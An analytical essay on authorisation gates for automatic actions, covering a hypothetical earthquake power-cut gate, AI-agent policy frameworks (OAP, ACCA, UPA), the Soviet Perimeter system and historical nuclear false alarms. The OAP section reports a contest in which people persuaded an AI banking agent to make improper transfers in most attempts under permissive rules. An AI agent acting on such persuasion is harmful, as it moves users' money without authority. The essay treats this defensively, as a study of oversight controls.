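The denominator, the chance of silence during a false alarm, is hard to measure. After ten years the grid's operators would have a record of about 20 false alarms. Even if the control room had answered every time, the true chance of silence could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, and the weight of silence could be as low as 6. Drills would add cases, but triggering the sensors by hand does not reproduce a surge that also cuts the telephone.

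The numerator depends on how well the control room is built. If it is strong enough that only 30% of severe earthquakes cause it to fall silent, the weight in the second row drops from 82 to 27. The gate is then also less necessary, because the operators can usually cut the power themselves.

A gate should weigh a dead line and an unanswered ring differently instead of treating both as "no contact". Suppose that 60% of severe earthquakes leave the line dead and 30% leave it ringing unanswered. During false alarms the figures are 1.05% and 0.04%, because surges can disable a line but don't make people leave the room. The weight of each signal is the ratio of its two rates, which is about 57 for a dead line and 750 for an unanswered ring.

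A second way of reaching the control room helps if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. If a radio link still worked in nine out of ten surges that cut the telephone, the chance of false silence would fall from 1.1% to about 0.1%. The radio would also survive some real earthquakes. If total silence followed 80% of them instead of 90%, the weight of that silence would still be about 800.

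### How long readings and approvals last

Each piece of evidence needs an expiry time. For the earthquake gate, the enabling order might last a week, a sensor's report half an hour (unless the sensor withdraws it sooner) and the final permit one minute. Shorter expiry times limit how old the evidence can be, but people must renew orders more often, and a report may expire during a real emergency. If the gate's clock stops, nothing expires, so a stopped clock should count as a fault that closes the gate.

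A timer measures only how old evidence is, and evidence can stop being relevant at any age. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates the validity of evidence from its applicability. For example, a ground-motion sensor's calibration certificate may have months to run when someone moves the sensor next to a quarry. The certificate is still genuine and in date, but it no longer describes how the sensor performs.

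Under the ACCA scheme, evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to current conditions. Shajari's main example is a financial trading agent whose developers tested it in calm markets. If the market becomes volatile, the test results no longer justify letting the agent trade alone, even though neither the agent nor its permissions have changed. ACCA can then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or limit it to making recommendations. This works only if something detects the change in the market and someone has recorded that the test results depended on calm conditions.

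Approvals also go out of date. Under UPA, an action that needs approval stays suspended until a person decides. Someone who approves it the next morning may be relying on a description written the night before, so it is safer to let old requests lapse when circumstances change quickly. UPA's outline of the process goes straight from approval to execution, and rechecking the other conditions in between would deal with outdated approvals.

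### Checking again at the moment of execution

Even a fresh permit can become wrong while the action it covers waits in a queue. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets permission to place an order, which joins a queue. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence leads ACCA to reduce the agent's trading limit. A worker that treats the order as already approved would still send it.

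ACCA prevents this with a counter called the authority epoch, which goes up by one each time the agent's authority changes. The order carries the number 41, the counter is now at 42, and the enforcement point refuses the order because the numbers differ. The agent may apply again, but the new request must pass every check under the reduced limit.

Some changes affect a single action and leave the agent's general authority unchanged. Shajari describes an agent that may place orders of up to $10,000 and has clearance from the compliance staff for one order of $8,000. If the staff withdraw that clearance, the limit is still $10,000, so the epoch does not change. A second counter would cover such cases, but Shajari's prototype does not include one.

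Even a last-moment check leaves a gap if the check and the action are separate steps, because a condition may change between them. To close the gap, the system that performs the action must compare the numbers and act in one indivisible operation. A database can do this for a record it holds. This is harder when the action takes place at an outside company or a physical breaker.

The earthquake gate's check may also need communications that the earthquake has destroyed. If the breaker controller had to query a database at head office, it would not act in many of the emergencies it was built for. Its designers could keep a copy of the epoch at the breaker station, but then a cancellation sent from head office might not reach the station. They have to decide whether it is worse to fail to act in an emergency or to act on a cancelled authorisation.

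Strong shaking usually ends within a minute or two, so the gate cannot require the ground to still be moving when the breakers open. It can instead check that the sensors are working and have not cancelled their reports.

### What a waiting period gains and costs

A waiting period gives false signals time to clear. Suppose a false sensor report lasts 10 minutes on average before the sensor's self-test withdraws it, and a telephone outage lasts 30 minutes on average. If a fault is equally likely to end at any moment, the chance that it outlasts a wait of h minutes is e^(−h/m), where m is its average length in minutes. The chance that both faults outlast a 10-minute wait is e^(−10/10) × e^(−10/30), or about 26%. The wait removes about three-quarters of the mistaken cuts that come from unrelated faults.

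But most mistaken cuts in the earlier example came from surges at the relay station that carries both signals. If the relay stays broken until a crew repairs it, both conditions remain wrong throughout the wait. Mistaken cuts then fall by only about 6%, from one every 46 years to one every 49.

Some fires will start during the ten-minute wait. If half of the fires that a cut would prevent begin in the first 20 minutes, and the rate declines steadily, about 29% begin in the first ten. The wait therefore reduces the gate's benefit by about 29% and avoids 6% of its mistakes. On these figures, it is not worth having unless somebody uses the time to find out what has happened.

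### Cancellation and a smaller first step

Releasing the action requires every condition to be met, but any authorised person should be able to cancel it, even from outside the control room. Suppose the gate is about to allow a mistaken power cut and alerts five people, including substation engineers and staff at a neighbouring grid. If each has an independent 50% chance of receiving the alert and recognising the mistake, at least one of them will be able to stop the cut about 97% of the time.

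Adding people also increases the number of wrong cancellations. If each of the five has a 2% chance of cancelling during a real earthquake, their cancellations alone stop the gate from acting in about 10% of real earthquakes. The five may also depend on the same mobile network, so it is safer to assume that they catch only nine mistaken cuts in ten. Uncancelled mistaken cuts then fall from one in 49 years to one in about 490 years, and the share of cuts that are correct rises from 4% to about 28%. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the people, and the wait matters because it gives them time to respond.

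A designer could add a rule that the waiting period runs only while at least one cancellation route works, which an automatic signal can test. The gate would then stay closed if a fault cut every route, but it would also stay closed if a disaster destroyed every route, leaving the power on.

If the action can be divided, the gate can take a small, reversible part of it first. At the start of the hold, the earthquake gate could cut power to one district with old gas pipes and restore it after 30 minutes unless the full cut follows. If 40% of the preventable fires would start in that district, this reduces the share of the benefit lost by waiting from 29% to about 18%. A mistaken first step affects one district instead of a region, and residents who report the power cut may reach someone who can cancel the full cut.

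For AI agents, the smaller step is often a practice version of the action or a lower limit. Shajari's example is a policy that restricts a less thoroughly tested trading model to simulated trades, with value limits and human confirmation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends nested limits on the files, network connections and budget an agent can use, so that even an approved action can do only limited damage. Tighter limits also prevent the agent from doing some useful work. Some actions, such as detonating a warhead, have no smaller version.

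### Four designs for AI agents

OAP, ACCA and UPA all put a check between an agent's decision and its effect. The *Two-Dimensional Framework* describes a more general pattern, the approval gate, which first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and sends everything else to a person. The four differ in how much of each design its developers have built.

| Design | Possible decisions | Built or measured | Proposed only |
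|---|---|---|---|
| OAP (Uchibeke) | Allow or deny | Working software for five agent frameworks; median decision time of 53 milliseconds | Escalation to a person; running totals across several calls |
| ACCA (Shajari) | Permit, deny, hold or escalate | A trading prototype that rejected out-of-date orders before they reached a simulated broker | The second counter; protection at outside providers; use outside trading |
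| UPA (*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*) | Allow, deny or approve | Example plug-ins that remove personal data and passwords | The wider architecture, with a method for evaluating it |
| Approval gate (*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*) | Deny, allow or ask a person | A description that cites the permission system of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | A general scheme for sorting actions by reversibility and impact |

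In ACCA, "hold" and "escalate" both prevent the action from proceeding. "Hold" means a required condition is still unresolved, which makes it closer to the earthquake gate's evidence-pending state than to its waiting period. "Escalate" means an authorised person must make a further decision.

The order in which a system applies its rules determines what happens when they conflict. Suppose one rule allows an agent to edit any company file and another requires approval for changes to the payroll. The approval gate applies the allow rule first, so the agent can change the payroll without approval. In UPA, a denial outranks a request for approval, which outranks permission, so the payroll change waits for a person to approve it. OAP's algorithm also checks for an approval requirement before it allows a call, although the software cannot yet send the approval request to anyone.

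UPA's order applies only between rules of equal priority. An administrator can override a denial by giving a permission a higher priority, so a mistake in setting priorities can open the gate. UPA denies an action that matches no rule, whereas the approval gate sends it to a person. Denial is safer if nobody is available, but asking a person lets useful work continue.

OAP has the most extensive test results. In a public contest, people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make improper transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under permissive rules and in none of 879 under the strictest rules. But Uchibeke describes the strictest setting as having no capabilities and a limit of $0, so OAP would have refused every transfer, including proper ones. The result is evidence that OAP can block a transfer even after someone has persuaded the model to make it, but it does not measure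 how well OAP separates good transfers from bad ones under rules that permit useful work. The contestants also chose which setting to attempt, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops OAP.

The speed measurements cover 1,000 requests in each configuration and exclude network travel time. Local checks took longer, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because each one started a separate program. Both figures are negligible compared with a waiting period of several minutes.

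ACCA's tests, which are scripted scenarios in a single field, show that the prototype follows its own rules, for instance by reducing authority when evidence stops applying and restoring it later. They do not measure how often it would miss a change its designers had not listed.

OAP and UPA are both described as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same decision. This makes a gate easier to test and its mistakes easier to trace, but it does not ensure that the inputs are correct, so two false earthquake reports will still open the gate every time.

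OAP, ACCA and UPA all block the action by default when information is missing. OAP's operators can choose to let calls through when the checking service is down. This option is meant for development or migration, and the log records that choice.

### The earthquake gate from start to finish

At nine on a Tuesday morning, after a series of small tremors, a shift supervisor issues an enabling order valid for seven days. The gate moves from disabled to enabled.

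At 3:10 on Friday morning, one ground-motion sensor reports severe shaking. The gate enters the evidence-pending state, and a ten-minute coincidence window opens. Four seconds later a second sensor reports the same. The third sends nothing, so the gate records its reading as unknown, but two reports are enough. The agent tries to call the control room, but the line is dead. The designers decided to count a line that stays dead for three minutes as silence, because an earthquake may well cut it.

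At 3:13 the gate enters the hold state. It cuts power to the district with old gas pipes and alerts the five people who can cancel. An automatic signal from a substation radio confirms that at least one route for cancelling works. The agent keeps trying the telephone, but nobody cancels.

At 3:23 the waiting period ends. The two sensors have not withdrawn their reports, the line is still dead and the enabling order has more than four days left. The gate moves to permitted and issues a permit for one regional power cut, valid for one minute. The breaker controller compares the permit's epoch with its own copy, repeats the checks and opens the breakers. The breakers report that they are open, and the gate moves to executed. The cut has used up the enabling order, so the gate expires and cannot permit another cut until an operator gives a new order.

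A surge at the relay station could have produced the same record if none of the five people had noticed the mistake in time. On the figures above, about seven in ten of the gate's regional cuts would be mistaken.

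## The Soviet Perimeter system and the dispute over automatic retaliation

In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a system for ordering nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Like the earthquake gate, it combines an enabling order, sensor confirmation and loss of contact. Most of the evidence suggests that an officer has to give the launch order, but that evidence is thin and some witnesses contradict each other. Popular accounts call the system the Dead Hand and describe it as launching missiles by itself.

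### From preliminary command to launch

Soviet missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that the leadership first had to issue a preliminary command that made it possible to send a launch order. The decision probably needed a conference call between the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, although no reliable information exists on who had to take part. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but that target does not cover mistakes by people with authority.

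The preliminary command is Perimeter's enabling condition. Because it does not order a launch, leaders could issue it on fairly weak evidence, such as an unconfirmed satellite warning. The General Staff's command centre would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Surviving leaders could then decide whether to launch. Podvig reports that they might not have responded to a single missile, or even a single explosion, presumably because they would have assumed it was an accident.

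The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed that nuclear explosions had occurred, that the leaders were dead and that the General Staff's central command post was gone. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in an earlier book that Podvig edited, gives a looser version, in which losing contact with the supreme commander is enough and either the central or the reserve centre may then launch with its own codes.

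Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, described a further check. If the sensors recorded an explosion but the lines to the General Staff still worked, Perimeter waited, probably for 15 minutes to an hour. If no more signs of attack appeared, it shut down, on the assumption that somebody was still alive to decide. If the lines were dead, it passed launch authority to the officers on duty in the bunker, so in his account a person still made the decision even when all the conditions were met.

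To reach the missiles after an attack had destroyed cables and radio stations, the officers would use Perimeter's command missiles, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. These would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the authorising codes. Missiles in silos could launch on this signal without any help from their crews. The United States once had similar communications rockets.

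This last stage may explain part of the popular story. A missile that launches after its crew has died is automatic in one sense, but it is carrying out an order that someone has given. Podvig drew this distinction when readers questioned him about *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), an article on his website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. Automatic transmission does remove one safeguard, since the missile crews can no longer question or refuse an order.

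### Whether anyone built the automatic version

Soviet planners considered letting a machine give the launch order. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes an original plan for Perimeter in which leaders would activate the command station on the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, the station would launch the command missiles. Leaders could cancel after a false alarm only if their message got through, so a broken cancellation line would have led to a launch, unlike in the earthquake gate. The planners rejected the scheme after considering the chance that nobody would be able to stop the process once it had begun.

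The best document on the question is an internal paper from 1985 in which Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had received too little attention. Under the proposal, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the idea lacked support in the leadership and that the command system never operated in this mode. Belyakov is unlikely to have asked for an automatic system if the country already had one, so his complaint is good evidence that it had none in 1985, though weaker evidence about later years.

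The remaining evidence comes mainly from interviews. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) questioned former Soviet officials for a Pentagon study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the interview records and summarised the disagreement in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. All four men in the table knew of a design in which sensors would trigger the command missiles.

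| Witness | Former position | Did the automatic trigger enter service? |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | Yes, but it was switched off except in a crisis |
| Vitalii Katayev | Official in the Central Committee's defence department | Yes, for use in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on strategy to the chief of the General Staff | No, the military judged it too dangerous and unreliable |
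| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | No, the chief of the General Staff rejected it |

Korobushin gave the most emphatic account. In 1992 he described a system, then in place, that would respond to light, radioactivity and air pressure and launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button. He may have meant only that the crews at the silos would not push a button, but he also named the sensors as the trigger, so his account describes more than the automatic transmission of launch orders. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, he replied that it was not switched on.

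There are reasons to discount this testimony. Korobushin had a motive to make the system sound formidable, because he brought it up to argue that an American plan to strike at Soviet leaders would have been futile. He also spoke in Katayev's office, with Katayev taking part, so the two men's statements that the trigger was in service were not fully independent.

Surikov, by contrast, claimed that he and his staff had designed the trigger. Hines and colleagues record him saying that his institute's director and a Central Committee secretary approved it, but that Marshal Akhromeev, then chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. If Surikov is right, Korobushin, the strongest witness for the automatic system, had himself advised against it. But Surikov was a designer outside the armed forces and might not have known if they later revived his idea.

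This testimony falls well short of a technical record. The accounts by Korobushin and Surikov are summaries that the interviewers wrote from notes, and Burr and Savranskaya acknowledge that time and selective memory distort such recollections. The chapter in Podvig's book also relies heavily on a few works by Yarynich and Blair, so later authors who repeat the same account do not necessarily add evidence. Podvig says that nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have.

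### Barrett's fault tree

An officer who must give the order is a safeguard only if he has some way to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Barrett's 2016 RAND paper on accidental nuclear war, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, describes an official in a hardened bunker who would know little more than that the sensors had registered a nuclear explosion and that the links to headquarters were dead.

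Barrett, who also led the 2013 early-warning model, draws the ways this could go wrong as a fault tree. A mistaken launch requires all of the following:

- Russia has a working Perimeter system.
- Russian leaders believe they are in a crisis or a conventional war with the United States.
- They switch Perimeter on.
- Its indicators falsely point to an American nuclear attack.
- The operator lets the launch proceed.

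Barrett does not give these conditions' probabilities, which would be multiplied together as in the 2013 model. Russia either has a working system or does not, so the probability of the first condition, unlike the others, would measure only an outsider's uncertainty. The crisis need not be mutual, since Russian leaders may see preparations for an attack where Americans see an exercise. Barrett also points out that some risk would remain even without crises if Russia left Perimeter on in calm times.

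The branch for false indicators requires an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of communications at about the same time. The explosion could be a terrorist bomb or a meteoroid that the sensors mistake for a weapon, and in either case it must resemble an American attack. The tree lists technical accidents, crime and cyberattacks as possible causes of the communications loss.

Drawn this way, the loss of contact appears independent of the explosion. If the links fail once, for an hour, during a 30-day crisis, the chance that they are down at the moment of an unrelated explosion is 1 in 720, or about 0.14%. But an explosion near Moscow could destroy the links. If it did so half the time, the chance would be 50%, which is 360 times as high.

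### One bomb, two conditions

Barrett's scenario follows this more dangerous path. A dispute over missile defence and energy grows into a standoff between Russia and several NATO members. Russian leaders raise the alert level and secretly switch on Perimeter, which gives an official in a bunker near Moscow the ability to launch. Two days later, terrorists explode a nuclear weapon near Washington and another in the Moscow region two minutes later.

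The Moscow explosion triggers the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters and its radio and television reception, but some of its links to the nuclear forces survive. The official has felt the blast, and his console shows all the required signs of a nuclear attack. He does not know what happened in Washington, which would have been the best clue that the United States was not the attacker. He has an hour in which he can launch, and he cannot learn anything more.

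Every instrument in this scenario works correctly. There has been a nuclear explosion, and the leadership is out of reach. The error is to treat these facts as proof that the United States has attacked. In the terms of the earthquake gate, silence has a weight of about 1, because a terrorist bomb that destroys the headquarters silences it as thoroughly as an American one. Loss of contact still shows that someone else may have to decide, but it gives almost no evidence of who attacked. An attack by a third country would produce the same result.

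The scenario assumes that one explosion is enough. Podvig and the chapter in his book both refer to explosions in the plural, without giving a number. If Perimeter required explosions at several distant places, one terrorist bomb would not open the gate. But neither would an attack that destroyed only Moscow, even though the system exists to respond to a strike on the leadership.

Requiring a signal from the early-warning system would also help distinguish a smuggled bomb from a missile attack, since a smuggled bomb leaves no missile track. The published conditions for the reserve post do not require this signal. Requiring it would make retaliation depend on radars and satellites that an attacker might destroy first, or that might miss a missile from a nearby submarine. Barrett recommends sensors that can distinguish an American attack from a terrorist one, but seismic, light and pressure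 sensors cannot identify who sent a bomb.

It is hard to predict what the officer would do. Beudot's student essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* relays two opinions from David Hoffman's history of the system. Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button, whereas Yarynich thought that the officers might see no point with half the world already destroyed. Beudot also mentions an accidental alert during which all but one of the Soviet officers did nothing or telephoned headquarters to check. That is encouraging about officers in general, but the officer in the bunker could not make that check because there would be no headquarters to telephone.

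### Waiting instead of launching on warning

Defenders of Perimeter argue that it makes a mistaken war less likely. Leaders who receive a warning of incoming missiles would otherwise have to launch within minutes or risk dying before they can respond. The journalist Thompson (2009) reports from his interviews with Yarynich that they could instead switch the system on and wait. Perimeter would stand down after a false alarm but retaliate after a real attack, even if the leaders were dead. Explosions on one's own territory are also much easier to confirm than distant launches.

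Barrett attributes a similar argument to Blair, who thought Dead Hand procedures could be less dangerous than launching on warning. Barrett adds that Soviet generals may have been the people who most needed to know about the system. This would answer the familiar objection that a secret deterrent deters nobody, because the generals' confidence in retaliation would allow them to wait.

The argument can be written as a comparison. Let q be the chance that a convincing false warning arrives during a crisis. Let a be the chance that leaders would launch on it without Perimeter, b the chance that they would do so with it, and g the chance that Perimeter itself leads to a mistaken launch during the crisis. Perimeter reduces the total risk if:

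q(a − b) > g

Suppose q is 2%, and Perimeter reduces the chance of a hasty launch from 50% to 25%. It would prevent a mistaken launch in one crisis out of 200. A terrorist nuclear explosion near Moscow in any given crisis is surely much less likely than that, so Perimeter would make the world safer. If leaders were already cautious, and Perimeter only reduced the chance from 2% to 1%, it would prevent a mistaken launch in one crisis out of 5,000. The risk from a meteoroid, a terrorist or a design fault might outweigh this smaller benefit. If leaders would launch on warning regardless, b equals a and Perimeter only adds risk.

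The argument therefore depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without the system, and the sources disagree about that. Podvig describes a strategy, adopted around 1970, of absorbing an attack before retaliating. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders with this strategy had little reason to hurry. But they could adopt it only if their orders would still reach the surviving missiles, so Perimeter may partly explain their patience.

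Korobushin, who was responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, told Hines instead that their main objective was to be able to launch as soon as they detected an attack. Radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Surikov went further and described the basic Soviet posture as striking first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not trust their systems to survive an attack. If either man was right, Perimeter did little to delay a Soviet launch.

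Leaders are not known to have ever received a false warning, switched Perimeter on and waited. The best-known Soviet false alarm, in 1983, came before the system entered service. Russia has also kept the faster option open. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a mass launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that such statements may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, and thinks the basic procedure has probably not changed.

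The comparison also leaves out a drawback of waiting. Because the preliminary command seems safer than a launch order, leaders may issue it more readily, and each use exposes the country to g. Repeated or longer crises give an unrelated explosion more time to occur.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain deals with the same problem through the prime minister's letters to its submarine commanders. Each new prime minister writes a set of identical letters, which officials destroy unopened when that prime minister leaves office. The contents are secret, but the choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

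A commander opens the letter only after concluding that the British state no longer functions. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. This is a loss-of-contact condition, but it only releases a letter, which may instruct the commander to do nothing.

The letters have no enabling condition tied to a crisis and are always on board. Someone writing one years earlier could not know who would attack or why, whereas a preliminary command is at least given in response to current events.

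The British arrangement gives a submarine commander far more opportunity to discover a mistake than Barrett's official has. A hidden submarine is hard to destroy, so its commander can listen for days, try other stations and perhaps learn what has happened. A broken transmitter would probably be back on the air by then. Barrett's official has one hour, in a bunker whose communication links may fail. But the British arrangement needs a submarine that can stay hidden and a commander who uses the time.

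### An American Dead Hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed a more automated system in the article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. They wrote that it might therefore be necessary to build an AI-based system, with responses decided in advance, that could carry out all three steps quickly enough. An enemy would then gain nothing by striking too fast for the president to react.

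Despite its name, this proposal differs from Perimeter, which acts only after detecting explosions. A system meant to save minutes before missiles land has to act on warnings of an attack, and the known false alarms have occurred at that stage. Yarynich's argument for delay therefore doesn't support the proposal. If the concern is a lack of time, better-protected communications and submarines would allow a president a delay that faster automation would eliminate.

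General Jack Shanahan, who then headed the Pentagon's centre for AI, rejected the idea about a month later. He supported using AI almost everywhere in the armed forces, but not in nuclear command. A machine-learning system would also be hard to train, because it needs examples and no country has ever launched nuclear missiles at the United States. Developers would have to use simulated attacks, and could not check how closely these resembled a real one.

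US policy has since moved against automatic launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act, weaker than a ban, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress.

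In 2022 Britain and France joined the United States in a statement committing to human control, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, which several nuclear-armed states opposed and which, like the two earlier statements, is not a treaty.

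A rule that a human must order the launch would rule out the machine in Belyakov's paper. But it would permit everything in Barrett's scenario, where a human orders the launch because of two indicators that were both triggered by the same bomb. The 2022 American wording also covers the actions that inform the decision. But a person who checks the sensors' output can catch their mistakes only with another source of information and enough time to consult it.

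## False evidence of nuclear attack and shared causes of error

People who received false warnings of nuclear attack have usually had another source of information and just enough time to check it. Most known false alarms came from an error in one channel of a warning system, which officers found by checking another. In a few cases, a single cause both cut communications and produced false signs of an attack, or came close to doing so.

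### Satellites and radar

American officers look for agreement between satellites and radar before they trust a warning, a principle known as dual phenomenology. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes the expected sequence. Satellites should detect a missile soon after launch. Radars should then pick it up within minutes if it came from a submarine, and several minutes later if it came from a silo in the Soviet Union.

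Satellites sense heat and radars track objects, so the same event rarely causes a false alarm in both. In 1960, echoes from the Moon caused a radar in Greenland to signal a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A satellite looking for rocket exhaust would not have detected a launch, but the United States had none in service yet. Satellites can also give false evidence of an attack. Phillips reports in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* that when infrared sensors were new, operators mistook a fire at a broken gas pipeline for an enemy laser jamming a satellite.

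Sensors that detect every launch also react to many other things. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, about seven a day. They counted another 147 about possible threats to North America, about two a week. Officers therefore had constant practice in dismissing alarms.

Only four of these events led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up:

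| Date | Apparent threat | Cause | Did a sensor report anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A missile from a submarine off Oregon | An old rocket body falling out of orbit | Yes, one radar |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Simulated data in a live computer | No |
| 15 March 1980 | A missile that might land in North America | A Soviet training launch | Yes, correctly |
| 3 June 1980 | Missiles from submarines and silos | A faulty chip in communications equipment | No |

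GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, adds a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980. A memorandum written at the time records only a display conference that day. This may explain why Phillips elsewhere counted five alerts, while NORAD's table has four. The list also conflicts with Marsh's statement that the sensor sites' own displays were clear in every case, because a radar reported a launch in October 1979.

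In the October case, Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, took a call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he wondered how to spend the four or five minutes before the missile was due to land, and later described the call as "chilling".

The March case shows a limit of dual phenomenology. The Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands, and Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the range of possible paths for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Satellites and radar can both correctly detect a missile while officers misjudge where it is going or what it carries. Barrett gives the example of an American long-range missile with a conventional warhead, which could look like a nuclear one on both Russian satellites and radar.

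Barrett also describes how the two kinds of sensor could fail for the same reason. In his scenario, low oil prices leave Russia unable to repair a radar or replace a satellite. One of the few satellites left then detects flares near American missile fields, and a piece of orbital debris destroys it before operators can learn more. The operators have one ambiguous signal, a silent satellite that might have been sabotaged, and a radar they cannot fully trust.

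### Simulated missiles on live screens

The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 arose downstream of the sensors. Requiring satellites and radar to agree cannot prevent errors in the computers that combine their reports or in the lines that carry the result.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command, and the Pentagon's main and reserve command centres all showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The four sets of screens agreed because they all displayed the output of one NORAD computer system, so together they were no better evidence than one screen.

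NORAD's staff exposed the error by contacting the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The satellites had detected none either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says officers were sceptical from the start partly because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm.

That article gives the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the press's similar account a distortion. It says the computers were being tested with software that simulated an attack, and the software's output somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Air Force then built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, which prevented this kind of error even though nobody knew exactly how it had happened.

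Documents firmly establish that the alarm happened, but some famous details are uncertain. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 missiles. The Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., while Phillips puts the start of the November alarm at 8:50 a.m. The number 2,200 also consists of 2s and 0s, the digits that appeared on the screens in June.

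Soviet officers made similar mistakes. Podvig describes a demonstration for a visiting Communist Party official at a Far East radar site in January 1978. The commander ran the main computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and every higher command centre, including the General Staff, received an alarm for a simulated Chinese attack. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 there was another alarm when a computer processed a missile track stored for calibration as if it were real. Neither alarm started the launch procedure.

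### The chip that typed the number two

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. In May and June 1980, equipment that prepared the messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

*False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter, describes the false alert of 3 June. SAC's screens first showed 2 missiles and then 200. Within two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screens also began showing missiles, and they soon showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's screens stayed clear throughout because their data came by another route.

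Hart and Goldwater list three clues that led officers to reject the warning within minutes: the sensors had reported nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. SAC and the Pentagon could check the sensors because the satellites and the main coastal radars sent data to them directly as well as through NORAD. The older northern radars sent data only to NORAD, so an error in their data alone would have been harder to detect from outside NORAD.

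The response caused further confusion. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But standing procedure for such a conference was to prepare for an attack, so Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

Three days later NORAD restored its computers to their 3 June configuration to find the fault. The false missile warnings returned, a new program meant to catch them failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

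NORAD afterwards changed the test message so that it no longer contained missile numbers. It also installed a display of what it was sending to other command posts, which it previously could not see. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. GAO testified in 1985 that fixing the 46-cent chip, along with the test procedures and facilities, had cost more than $16 million.

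This incident is unusually well documented, with a memorandum from the same week and a Senate report four months later. Air Force analysts concluded that the chip was to blame, but some doubt remains because Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly and only people could order an attack. The record supports this conclusion for a false alarm in a calm month, when the warning display was absurd. They were less sure that the same officers could have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. The Secretary of Defense also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Familiarity with false alarms makes people less likely to act on a false alarm but more likely to fail to act on a real one.

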